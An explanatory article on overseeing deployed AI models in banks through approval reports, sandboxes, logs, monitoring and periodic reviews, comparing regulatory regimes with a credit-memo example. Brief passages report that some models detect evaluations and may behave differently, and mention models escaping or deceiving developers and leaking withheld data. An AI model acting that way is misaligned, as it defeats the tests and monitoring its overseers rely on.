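# Oversight of deployed AI models through their whole life: approval reports, sandboxes, live monitoring and periodic risk reviews

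## What is lifecycle oversight of an AI model?

Lifecycle oversight is the practice of checking an AI model for as long as an organisation uses it. The checks take place when the organisation decides to adopt the model, while the model runs, and in each task where its output affects somebody. The alternative is a single examination before release, after which everyone treats the model as approved. US bank regulators began asking for checks through a model's whole life in 2011. They had in mind the statistical models that price loans and measure risk. Banks and other companies began to adopt large language models after ChatGPT's success in 2023, and the older practice suits these models only in part.

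### Model, system and task

A large language model is a program that produces text. It contains billions of numbers, called parameters, that nobody sets by hand. The developer, meaning the organisation that trains the model, has it predict each next fragment of a word in a large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. The developer then trains the model further to follow instructions. When a user types a request, the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same request can produce different answers. The parameters contain no list of rules that an inspector could read, so people find out what the model does mostly by running it.

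Suppose a bank licenses a language model to draft credit memos. A credit memo is an internal document in which a loan officer describes a loan applicant, its accounts and its risks for the colleagues who decide on the loan. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*, by Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues at Wells Fargo (2025), lists chatbots that retrieve and summarise outside research for credit memos among banks' uses of generative AI. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that puts a model to use.

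The bank builds a system around the model. A search component fetches the borrower's accounts and some research reports, a standing instruction specifies how the model should lay out a memo, filters hold back confidential data, and a screen shows the officer the draft. The task is what people use the system for, in this case preparing a decision on a particular loan.

The model, the system and the task can each go wrong while the other two are sound. The model may invent a figure. Bhattacharyya and colleagues warn of summaries that describe the trend correctly but get the financial numbers badly wrong, an error that a hurried reader is likely to miss. The system may go wrong because its search component fetches last year's accounts, which the model then summarises accurately. The task may go wrong because the drafts are so good that officers stop opening the accounts. An examiner who tests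 only the model may find the invented figure, but cannot discover that the system fetched old accounts or that officers stopped reading them.

Knowledge of the whole arrangement is also divided, since the developer knows how it trained the model and the bank knows its borrowers and officers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on 87 papers and three workshops, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. A recurring complaint in the report is that developers and hosting companies hold only part of the information, and that a developer may not know how customers use its model unless they tell it. The report collects opinions more than measurements, but on this point the opinions come from the people who lack the information.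 Regulators still hold deployers responsible despite these gaps. China's National Financial Regulatory Administration (2026), in its *Guiding Opinions* on how banks and insurers should build and use AI, made "whoever uses it is responsible" its first principle, so a bank is responsible even for a model whose inner workings it cannot inspect.

### Three stages and six instruments

Oversight of the bank's model covers three stages. Introduction covers the decision to adopt the model, from the first proposal to the day it goes live. Operation means running the system. Application means using it for a particular task that affects people, here drafting a memo that the bank uses in deciding whether a firm gets its loan. Operation and application happen at the same time but raise different questions. For example, the service may operate properly, answering every request within two seconds, on a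 day when its drafts understate the debts of every family-owned firm, which is a problem with application.

Official schemes divide the lifecycle into more stages. In *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, wants institutions to assess the risks of each use of AI at the outset and again later. When it presented the report, the FSB listed seven stages, from inception to retirement. The Chinese regulator lists six, from needs analysis to evaluation and exit. But when a bank licenses a model, much of the design and training happens at the developer, where the bank can't see it. The division into introduction, operation and application covers only what the bank itself decides.

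The introduction of a model begins with testing. Staff at the developer and then at the bank give the model prepared cases and score its answers, for instance by requesting memos on old loans whose accounts they know well. The results go into a feasibility report, which the board or one of its committees uses to decide whether to approve the model. The report must show that the model suits the task and that the bank can manage the risks. A sandbox lets the bank try the system with restrictions before relying on it heavily. In a technical sandbox, the model runs in an isolated computing environment where its errors can't affect real accounts. A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited trial of the product, monitored by a supervisor.

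From its first day live, the system keeps an operational log of what the model received, produced and did. If a borrower complains in March about a refusal in January, the bank can look up which accounts the model was given. Embedded monitoring consists of automatic checks inside the running system that examine the model's inputs, outputs, actions or internal states as they occur. One such check might compare every figure in a draft with the source accounts and hold the draft back if they disagree. The log and the monitoring both serve operation and application. The periodic risk report is produced on a schedule, such as every quarter, and covers models already in use. Reviewers go through the logs, alarms and complaints to reassess what risk remains and whether the bank is still willing to accept it.

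### Why one check before release is not enough

A test result describes how one version of a model performed on one set of cases on one date. Drift is any change after approval in the model, its data, its users or its tasks that makes earlier test results less reliable.

A sudden change is most likely to come from the vendor. Participants in the NIST workshops described how hard it is to keep up with rapid releases and to check, before each new feature goes live, that they can monitor it and that it fits their policies. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) describes a hypothetical hedge fund that trades on news using a licensed model. The vendor upgrades the model and the fund's pattern of returns shifts, but no alarm sounds because every component still works as specified. The same could happen at the bank. A new version might write smoother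 memos but mention breached loan conditions less often, while every server stays up and every request gets an answer. The board's approval is only a document, so it can't stop the new version from drafting memos. The bank can ask for a contract that keeps it on a fixed version, but this helps only as long as the vendor keeps that version in service.

The way people use the system changes more slowly. Suppose the bank tested its system on mid-sized manufacturers, but by autumn loan officers are using it for start-ups with eight months of accounts, and a few have begun to ask it whether to lend at all. Nobody decided on either change. Bhattacharyya and colleagues count this among the heightened risks of generative AI, since a general model can be used for purposes the bank didn't approve. An older credit-scoring formula limited this risk because it accepted a dozen fields and returned only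 a score, so officers couldn't use it for other tasks.

Sometimes the bank deliberately changes the model's task. It gives the drafting tool access to e-mail and then to the loan-booking system, and the tool becomes an agent, which the FSB describes as an autonomous system that can plan and carry out complex goals. Previously, a mistake was a wrong sentence that a reader could strike out. Now the model can send a message or raise a credit limit by mistake, even though its parameters may be identical to those the bank tested.

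Rare failures differ from drift because they are present from the start. A fault that affects one memo in ten thousand will most likely not appear in a test of five hundred, but a bank that drafts fifty thousand memos a year should expect about five faulty ones. Test conditions also hide faults. Rao and colleagues point out that most evaluations before release take place in controlled settings, without the variety of real use, and that some models have been able to detect when they are being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently at other times.

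Drift is also hard to spot by watching the live system. To tell whether the model's answers have got worse, somebody has to know the right ones, and according to research that Rao and colleagues cite, in live use these often arrive late, are expensive to obtain or never arrive. In the credit memo, a clerk can check a revenue figure against the accounts the same afternoon. But the bank learns whether the memo's judgement of the borrower's prospects was sound only when the borrower repays or defaults, perhaps four years later, and by then it has probably replaced the model more than once.

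### The origin in bank model risk management

In 2011, after the financial crisis of 2007–2009, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which bankers call SR 11-7. It was written for models that turn data into numbers, such as the chance that a borrower defaults. The guidance defines model risk as the harm that can follow from decisions based on incorrect or misused outputs. It attributes this risk mainly to errors in models and to the use of sound models outside the setting they were built for.

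Earlier guidance focused on validation, which means checking that a model performs as expected. SR 11-7 also covered sound development and use, as well as governance, meaning clear responsibilities and someone with the authority to restrict a model. Validators were generally expected to have no stake in the result, and they also needed the competence to find faults and the standing to get them fixed. Once a model was in use, banks were expected to monitor it, compare its forecasts with actual outcomes, study the cases where staff overruled it, and review it at least once a year. The same principles applied to vendor models, for which banks also needed a contingency plan in case the vendor withdrew.

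The regulators assumed that a model would stay the same unless the bank revised it, though they told banks to watch for changes in markets, products and clients. They said that only approved people should be able to change the code, that every change should be recorded, and that the bank's inventory should give the period for which each model was "expected to remain valid". Aldridge and Krawciw describe the assumption as consistent outputs for consistent inputs between reviews, and argue that any system that retrains in production violates it by design. Their criticism is slightly unfair to SR 11-7, which asked for a lot of monitoring. It also applies imperfectly to the credit memos, because a licensed language model does not normally retrain itself on the bank's work.

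Still, the memos fit the assumption poorly. The same input can produce different memos even when nobody changes the model, because each answer is partly random. Only the vendor's staff can alter the model, and the bank may never see their change log. SR 11-7 starts from a clear statement of purpose, whereas a general model will attempt whatever the officers type. Comparing forecasts with outcomes, perhaps the most informative check in the 2011 guidance, is also harder to apply. If a model forecasts a 3 per cent default rate, the bank can count the defaults, but a memo is several pages of prose with no forecast to check.

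The regulators limited their definition of a model to methods with quantitative output, so a tool that drafts memos was either a borderline case or outside the definition. Bhattacharyya and colleagues still base their scheme for generative AI on SR 11-7, adding tests for invented facts and offensive language. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) has since replaced SR 11-7 and leaves generative and agentic AI out of scope. Many firms seem to have little oversight of their own in place. Aldridge and Krawciw reviewed the regulatory filings of 100 of the largest US money managers and found that 75 disclosed some use of AI, but only 24 of those disclosed a formal policy for governing it. Some of the others may have a policy and not mention it, so the true gap could be smaller.

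At every stage of a model's life, the value of oversight depends on what people can see, how soon they can see it, and which of them can act. For example, if a bank's model writes a memo that overstates a borrower's revenue, the loan officer can spot the error within minutes by opening the accounts, but can correct only the memo, not the model. The developer can correct the model, but will probably never see the memo unless the bank sends it. The board can stop use of the model, but may not learn of the problem until it reads a quarterly report, hundreds of loans later.

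## What do current rules require at each stage?

Where the bank lends determines whether anyone must approve, log or re-examine its memo-drafting tool. In China, its risk committee will probably have to approve the tool before staff may use it. US federal guidance on models excludes language models. The European Union sets strict duties for software that assesses the creditworthiness of people, but not of companies. Most of these rules apply to organisations that use models, but a smaller group, from California and the European Union, applies to developers of the largest models.

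### Whom the rules cover

China's National Financial Regulatory Administration sent its *Guiding Opinions* to banks, insurers, wealth managers and financial holding companies on 18 June 2026, as document No. 8 of that year. Despite the title, the regulator instructs its local offices to correct institutions that neglect the policy and to punish violations. The document attaches no penalty to any particular point, so how strictly each is enforced will depend on how inspectors interpret it.

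US bank regulators moved in the opposite direction on 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with guidance that the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-13, announced the same guidance to national banks. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Even for the models it covers, the agencies promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance.

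A language model at a US bank is therefore subject to general banking supervision. In a footnote, the Federal Reserve and other agencies tell banks to use their ordinary risk management and governance practices to determine the controls for any tool outside the guidance. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that generative tools are not exempt from the general expectations for banks. The agencies can also still act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner would have little basis to fault the bank just for skipping a formal validation of its memo tool, but would have grounds to act if the bank lent on invented revenue figures for months because nobody checked them.

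By June 2026, regulators had begun to ask about AI in routine bank examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. In September, the umbrella group of the state banking agencies, which supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

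On 4 November the OCC (2026) partly filled the gap left by the April guidance by giving its examiners a framework for "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI of every kind. The framework has sixteen components, from permitted use to internal audit, and the OCC regards it as applying mainly to generative and agentic models. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), stresses that the framework creates no expectations or enforceable standards for banks. But bank staff can read the framework to learn most of the questions examiners are likely to ask.

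British and Canadian regulators define models more broadly. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of banks, set out five principles of model risk management in its supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024. The statement counts methods with qualitative output as models, so a tool that writes prose can qualify. However, it covers only banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models. Guideline E-23, from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, names AI and machine learning in its definition and will cover federally regulated banks and insurers of every size from 1 May 2027. Neither document is a statute, but supervisors in both countries expect firms to follow them and have made no promise like Washington's.

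The EU's AI Act of 2024, which is backed by fines, sorts AI systems by use and classes some uses as high-risk, including evaluating a natural person's creditworthiness. A credit memo about a household or sole trader may therefore count as high-risk, but one about a manufacturing company does not. The heaviest duties fall on the provider, who develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name. Under Article 25, an organisation such as a bank that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties as well as the deployer's, even if it trained no model itself.

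The Act as passed applied these duties to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Compliance staff should take the date from the consolidated text, since a plan based on the 2024 version may use the wrong one.

Separate EU duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet these duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue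 above $500 million. The typical bank that licenses a model is far below both computing thresholds and has no duties under either set of rules.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also concerns developers but has no legal force. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It includes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and federal legislation may follow (The Free Press Journal, 2026, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms more critically, as instructions to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

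### Introduction: approval and testing

A Chinese bank's board must name a specialised committee responsible for AI, whose tasks include keeping the bank's use of AI within what its risk management can handle. The risk management committee must also approve each high-risk application before it starts. High-risk applications include trading, asset valuation, credit approval, insurance underwriting and claims, and risk management. They also include applications that directly affect customers' interests and whether a financial contract is formed.

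In the Chinese text of the *Guiding Opinions*, every item on that list describes an application of generative AI. In the English version published alongside it, any AI used in credit approval seems to count as high-risk. Under the Chinese wording, a conventional scoring formula is not automatically high-risk, but the bank must still grade it by scale, complexity, effect on customers and how much the business depends on it. Somewhat oddly, a formula that rejects applicants by itself might therefore never go to the risk committee, while a language model that drafts memos for a human reader probably must, because its work involves credit approval.

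For the same tool, OCC examiners are instead to consider what happens if it fails, how much agency the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it, and to give less weight to technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting, a use close to the bank's own. So the memo tool could be in the top tier in Shanghai and near the bottom in New York.

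The OCC's approach is better at distinguishing dangerous tools from merely new ones, but it relies on the tool not changing after classification. Morrison Foerster explains that a bank may document, before launch and after any material change, what a system is for, what it is not for, who may use it, what data it may access, and what actions it may take. The bank would then document connecting the drafting tool to its loan-booking system, but probably not officers gradually ceasing to open the accounts over several months, because nobody decides to make that change or files a record of it.

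The Chinese regulator is the more specific of the two on testing. It asks for stress tests, tests with inputs designed to mislead the model, and checks on how stable the model's answers are when the data contain noise or errors. A bank that buys a model must do its own assessment of the model's strengths, weaknesses and fit. It may bring in an outside generative model only after registration with the cyberspace authorities. Banks elsewhere face no such state check on a licensed model before they use it for lending.

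For conventional models, the Federal Reserve and the other US agencies say that validation generally comes before first use. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model sooner if it tells the people concerned about the model's limitations and either restricts its use or monitors it more closely. The agencies acknowledge that vendors may withhold code, data or methods, but still consider it important to validate vendor products.

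In the EU, the provider of a high-risk system must test it before release and manage its risks throughout its life. The provider must also carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. For credit-scoring systems, the provider does this check without an outside body. Before a bank first uses a credit-scoring system, it must assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights.

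Developers of the largest models don't need permission from the EU or California to release one, but they must provide information. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, covering matters such as intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Signatories of the EU code send the Commission's AI Office a confidential report that describes the model, its systemic risks and their safeguards, and explains why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. These reports could help a bank choose a vendor, but they cover risks such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, not how often the model misstates a borrower's debt. The bank also doesn't receive the EU report.

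### Operation and application: logs, monitoring and the power to stop

The rules differ most visibly on how long logs must be kept. The Chinese regulator requires a bank to keep them for at least as long as the business lasts, so logs for a ten-year loan would be kept for at least ten years. This requirement appears in a passage on records of model development, changes and training, so it may not cover every draft. The regulator is clearer about key decisions that affect customers' rights or have a material financial effect. For these, the bank must keep the original data, the reasoning path and a record of any thresholds triggered, and must have a person review the decision.

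The EU requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, unless other law requires longer. Banks keep these logs with the records that financial services law already requires, so they may hold them for longer. Six months is enough time to investigate a complaint about a recent loan refusal, but far too short to learn from loan defaults. SB 53 sets no minimum period for keeping logs of a model's use, and US bank regulators set none for AI.

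Nearly every regime calls for monitoring, usually without setting a numerical threshold. The Chinese regulator wants banks to monitor AI in actual business use and track shifts in the data. A person must be able to intervene at the critical points of high-risk applications. Banks must also define when to stop a model in an emergency and when to retire it, and have a backup system or manual process ready. For the memo tool, a bank might require drafting to stop if more than 2 per cent of memos contain a wrong figure, with officers then writing memos by hand. The regulator lets each bank choose its threshold, so a bank can set one too high to ever be reached.

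The same text requires that, in high-risk settings, AI the bank cannot sufficiently explain serve only as an aid, with a person making the final decision. Large language models seem to fall under this limit, since nobody can read the reason for an answer from billions of parameters. The limit changes little on paper for the credit memos, because an officer already signs them, but it is harder to check whether the officer really makes the decision.

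The OCC's framework distinguishes a human "in the loop", who reviews and approves each output before anyone uses it, from a human "on the loop", who watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in. Morrison Foerster reports that the choice can depend on the possible consequences, the tool's autonomy, whether an error is reversible and the number of cases. Volume often decides the matter, since a team can approve fifty memos a day but not fifty thousand card payments. The framework also directs attention beyond average performance to rare events that could do material harm, which a bank would miss if it reported only an average accuracy of 99 per cent.

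EU law does the most to move information between the deployer and the developer of a system. A deployer of a high-risk system must assign oversight to competent people, follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system in use. If it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. The provider must run a post-market monitoring plan to collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale. This addresses the complaint from the NIST workshops that a developer may not know how customers use its model. But if the bank has itself become the provider by building a credit tool around a licensed model, the reports due to the provider stay within the bank. The company that trained the model must supply documentation to those who build on it, but it does not automatically receive their failure data.

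### Periodic reviews and incident reports

The guidance that replaced SR 11-7 dropped the yearly review and instead bases the frequency on the model, its importance and how often it changes. The Chinese regulator specifies only "regularly" for AI risk assessments and algorithm audits. British and Canadian supervisors tie the frequency to the risk of each model. This flexibility makes sense for a model that never changes, but it also lets a bank go a long time without a review before anyone can say it has missed one.

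Developers face firmer deadlines. Signatories of the EU code must update the model report for their most capable models at least every six months unless, for example, the model has not changed or a more capable successor is due in less than a month. They must update it sooner if they have reason to believe their earlier argument for acceptable risk no longer holds. Under SB 53, large developers must review their published safety frameworks once a year.

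SB 53 also covers models that a developer uses only inside the company, which a rule triggered by public release would miss. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the page that introduces the state's reporting portal, quotes the provision. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and reports to the office in writing. Developers submit the summaries confidentially, which may encourage candour but prevents customers and outside researchers from checking them.

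Incident reports have the shortest deadlines. A developer covered by SB 53 must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Providers of high-risk systems in the EU have 15 days for most serious incidents, 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The EU code gives developers similar deadlines, plus 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Chinese regulator requires institutions to report that they use generative AI in services to the public or in high-risk applications, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

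These deadlines apply only once someone notices the incident. Under SB 53, for example, the 15 days start when the developer discovers it. The definitions of an incident also leave out most failures of the bank's tool. California's definition covers injury and death, catastrophic harm, and models that escape or deceive their developers in dangerous ways, but not an overstated revenue figure. In the EU, a tool that systematically disadvantages applicants of one ethnic group could count as a serious incident, because the definition includes breaches of law that protects fundamental rights. A tool that gets everybody's debts wrong probably would not count, however much money the bank lost.

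### The regimes side by side

A dash means that the main terms contain nothing specific on the point. The EU's high-risk duties appear as in the 2024 Act.

| Rules and whom they cover | Force | Approval | Testing | Logs | Monitoring | Periodic review | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, *Guiding Opinions*: banks and insurers | Official guidance; regulator punishes violations | Risk committee, for high-risk uses | Stress and adversarial tests; own assessment of outside models | At least the life of the business | In live use, with human intervention and stop conditions | Regular, no interval | No deadline; must report high-risk or public generative uses |
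| US, SR 26-2 and Bulletin 2026-13: mainly banks above $30 billion; not generative AI | Not enforceable | Validation, generally before first use | Scaled to the model's importance | Documentation, no period | Ongoing | Depends on the model | – |
| US, OCC framework: examiners of national banks | No requirements for banks | Suggested at key points of the lifecycle | Scaled to the use | No fixed period | Average performance and rare failures | Internal reports scaled to risk | Existing duties only |
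| UK, SS1/23: banks that use their own capital models | Supervisory expectation | Board approves the overall framework | Independent validation | Documentation, no period | Ongoing | Depends on the model's tier | – |
| Canada, E-23: federally regulated banks and insurers, from 1 May 2027 | Supervisory expectation | Scaled to the model's risk rating | Independent review | Documentation, no period | Ongoing | Depends on the risk rating | – |
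| EU AI Act: providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Statute with fines | Conformity assessment; rights assessment by some deployers | Before release | At least six months | Provider's post-market plan; deployer's oversight | Throughout the system's life | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 in the widest cases |
| EU AI Act and code: developers of models with systemic risk | Statute; code voluntary | None; model report to the AI Office | Model evaluations | – | After release, under the code | At least every six months for the most capable models | 2 to 15 days under the code |
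| California, SB 53: mainly large frontier developers | Statute with fines | None; transparency report at release | Published summaries of risk assessments | – | Under the developer's own framework | Framework yearly; internal-use summaries every three months or on another schedule | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| White House accord: six US companies | Voluntary | Board oversight | – | – | Internal monitoring | Independent audits | – |

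### Cost, speed and proportionality

Heavy rules cost small firms more, relative to their size, than large ones. Suppose an independent test of the memo tool costs $150,000. That is $50 per loan officer at a bank with 3,000 of them, but $5,000 per officer at a bank with 30, which may well decide not to use the tool. The FSB notes in its June 2026 consultation that an institution which does not adopt AI may be less able to monitor and manage risks such as fraud. If only the largest banks can afford to comply, the rules also protect them from competition.

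The other complaint is that oversight is too slow. A committee that meets every quarter may find that the vendor has replaced the version it is about to approve. Rules also become outdated, and those written for chatbots in 2023 would have been little help with agents that book loans. The US agencies said they left generative AI out of the April guidance because the technology was changing so quickly. The OCC calls its later framework a living document and expects to update it regularly.

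The FSB responds with a proportionate approach. It proposes twelve sound practices as options and does not intend to create an international standard. Large, complex and highly connected institutions may need more robust versions, especially where AI supports critical functions. Smaller institutions, and larger ones with low-risk uses, can apply only the relevant practices or modify them. The Chinese regulator takes a similar approach in firmer language. Jiang (2026) reports in *Nation promotes safe AI adoption in finance* that the regulator called for stronger "risk-based, tiered management".

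Making oversight proportional answers much of the complaint about cost, but regulators have to choose what to make it proportional to. The $30 billion threshold in the US guidance and the $500 million threshold in California are based mainly on the size of the firm, while the EU's high-risk class and the Chinese list are based on use. Use is the better measure for a borrower, because a refusal based on an invented figure does the same damage at a small bank as at a large one. The US agencies partly concede this by saying that their guidance may also be relevant to a smaller bank with significant exposure to model risk. Firm size can also be a misleading measure of risk to the financial system as a whole, because if four hundred small banks rent the same model, each has a modest exposure but all of them share its errors.

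One weakness of grading by use is that the bank usually does the grading. Each lower grade saves it work, and the staff who propose a tool generally know more about it than the staff who check the grade. A fixed list like the Chinese one removes much of that discretion, but it sends some harmless tools to the risk committee. The fixed list seems safer for lending, where the list is short and the harm to a customer is easy to name. It would work less well for the hundreds of minor uses that a large bank now has.

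The US agencies' exception for urgent needs is a more practical answer to the complaint about speed. Under it, the bank could let ten experienced officers use the vendor's new version for the memos on the day it arrives, provided they check every figure. Everyone else would stay on the old version, if the vendor still offers it, while the validators finish their work. The bank would lose little time and would limit the damage if the new version turned out to be worse.

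Testing still has a fixed cost, which small banks can reduce mainly by sharing it. The Chinese regulator encourages large institutions to pass AI technology and management experience to smaller ones, and smaller ones to work together. If several banks tested the same memo tool together, each would pay only part of the cost, but each would still have to check the tool against its own borrowers and its own officers' habits.

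## What should a board see before a model is introduced?

Whatever the law requires, the feasibility report should give a board or its risk committee the information it would need to refuse a model sensibly. The report is a request to approve one model for one task. Its main part should be short enough for every director to read, with the test results and contracts attached. The table shows how the bank might describe its memo-drafting tool on a single page, using hypothetical figures.

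| Item | Entry for the credit-memo tool |
|---|---|
| Task | Draft memos on companies with at least three years of accounts, about 50,000 a year. No start-ups, no households, no advice on whether to lend |
| Alternatives | Officers write by hand: 3 hours a memo. Template without AI: 2.5 hours. Tool: 2 hours, including checks |
| Evidence on own data | 500 memos on past loans, 6 with a serious error (1.2%). Upper 95% limit: about 2.6%. Highest acceptable rate: 2%. **Not yet met** |
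| Risk tier | High, because the bank relies on the memos when it lends |
| Permissions and data | Reads the borrower's accounts and licensed research. Cannot send e-mail, change loan records or open other clients' files |
| Safeguards | Software compares figures with the accounts; an officer checks and signs every memo |
| Residual risk | 120 to 260 memos a year with a serious error that the officer misses |
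| Fallback | Officers write memos by hand from the next working day |
| Cost | $1.2 million a year, against $3.5 million of officers' time saved |
| Accountable person | Head of business lending |
| Suspension and exit | Stop if serious errors exceed 2% in a monthly sample, or if the vendor changes the model without notice. Six months' service after the contract ends |
| Recommendation | Do not approve for general use yet; test 1,500 new memos |

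### How to read the page

A narrow description of the task lets the bank compare later use with what the committee approved. If officers begin using the tool for start-ups, anyone who reads the page can see that the committee did not approve that use.

With officers' time at $70 an hour, the tool is worth $2.3 million a year more than writing by hand. But the template, a form that copies figures straight from the accounts, would save $1.75 million of time for perhaps $200,000, and it can't introduce made-up figures. The language model is therefore worth only about $750,000 a year more than the best option without AI, and the committee should weigh that sum against the tool's risks.

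The evidence has to come from the bank's own loans, because a vendor's test scores are a poor guide to how the model handles this bank's borrowers. Bhattacharyya and colleagues want the sample to represent the whole range of documents. If the records have no useful labels, they suggest using software to group similar documents, then sampling from each group. People must still read the resulting memos, which makes a large test expensive.

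Bhattacharyya and colleagues base the risk tier on how much the business relies on the output, how much damage an error could do, how complex the model is, and whether the bank can operate the controls it needs. The tier determines the minimum amount of testing, so people outside the project should assign it.

Permissions are probably the most dependable safeguard on the page. An officer may forget to check a figure, but a tool with no connection to the e-mail system can't send an e-mail. The permissions entry should also cover data, since users can sometimes get a model to reveal information it was instructed to withhold. Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend testing for this before launch.

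To estimate the residual risk, the bank combines the model's error rate with the share of errors that officers miss. At an error rate of 1.2 per cent, 600 of the 50,000 drafts a year would reach an officer with a serious error. In a trial, officers caught 40 of 50 errors that testers had planted, so they would miss about 120 a year. If the true error rate were 2.6 per cent, they would miss 260. Even that may be too low, because officers tend to check more carefully in a trial than they will in routine work a year later.

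The cost entry depends on the same checks, because the forecast of two hours a memo includes the time officers spend comparing the draft with the accounts. If they stop checking, the savings will exceed the forecast and the main safeguard will be gone, so the bank should treat unexpectedly large savings as a warning.

Cutting staff to save money can also undermine the fallback. Without the tool, the bank needs another 50,000 hours of work a year, or about 28 people. If it has let those people go, it can't immediately return to writing memos by hand. The report should state how many trained staff the bank will keep and how long they could write the memos without the tool.

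A single named manager should be accountable for the tool and have the power to switch it off. The head of business lending knows the work best but also benefits from the savings, so the bank would be wise to give its chief risk officer the same power. The committee should set the conditions for suspension at this stage, before thousands of officers depend on the tool and suspending it becomes disruptive.

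### Six errors in 500

The bank counts an error as serious if it could change the lending decision, for example a debt understated by a tenth or a breached loan condition that the memo leaves out. Before the test, the committee decided that no more than 2 per cent of drafts could contain a serious error. The testers found such errors in six of 500 drafts, so the overall rate of 1.2 per cent is within the limit.

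But another 500 memos might have contained nine or ten. By the usual 95 per cent standard, which allows for luck in the sample, the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.6 per cent, or 1,300 faulty drafts a year. The committee was willing to accept 1,000. The best single estimate is still 1.2 per cent, so the test does not show that the tool is too error-prone, but 500 memos are too few to establish whether it meets the limit when the result is this close. To pass with a sample of that size, the tool could have made at most three serious errors.

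A new test of 1,500 memos would probably settle the question. If the error rate stayed the same, the testers would find 18 serious errors and the upper limit would fall to about 1.9 per cent. At an hour per memo, the extra checking would cost about $105,000. The delay could cost more, since the tool is supposed to save nearly $300,000 of officers' time a month. The committee could reduce that loss by letting a small group use the tool while a second person checks every memo and records the errors. Those memos could serve as the new test, provided the bank fixes their number in advance and doesn't stop early because the result looks good.

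### What changes when the bank buys the model

A bank that licenses a model can support less of its report with evidence. Bhattacharyya and colleagues note that vendors usually share few details of how they developed their generative models. They also consider the training data so large that checking its quality is virtually impossible. They recommend that banks review published research on the model's strengths and weaknesses and compare the model with alternatives. This review can warn a bank of known faults, but it doesn't replace testing the model on the bank's own loans, which is often the only evidence in the report that the vendor didn't produce or select.

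The bank's own test results also go out of date as soon as the vendor replaces the tested version.

Dependence on a few suppliers is harder to see from inside one bank. Suppose the bank names a second memo tool, from another software company, as its fallback. If both companies rent the same underlying model, a fault or outage in that model will disable both tools at once. The report should name the model and cloud provider behind each product, as well as the company that sells it.

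Some contract terms help, though each has limits. Notice of changes gives the bank time to repeat its test. To retest 1,500 memos, the bank might need 60 days' notice and early access to the new version. Urgent security fixes can't wait that long, but the vendor can report them on the same day. A fixed version keeps the evidence valid for longer, and the contract should guarantee that version for a minimum period, perhaps a year.

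Audit rights let the bank see the vendor's test results and its record of failures. A vendor with thousands of customers is unlikely to let each of them inspect its premises, so an independent auditor's report is often the realistic alternative. The exit terms should require the vendor to return the bank's logs and instructions in a usable format, delete its data, and continue the service for some months while the bank moves to a replacement. The bank should also make sure it owns its test memos and the correct answers, because it will need them to judge the next vendor.

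A small bank usually has to accept the vendor's standard terms. If these let the vendor change the model without notice, the report should say so, and the bank can run a few dozen old cases through the tool every week. This test would reveal a large change in the model but not a rise in serious errors from 1 to 2 per cent, so the committee might reasonably approve the tool only for memos on small loans.

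### The developer's counterpart: safety cases

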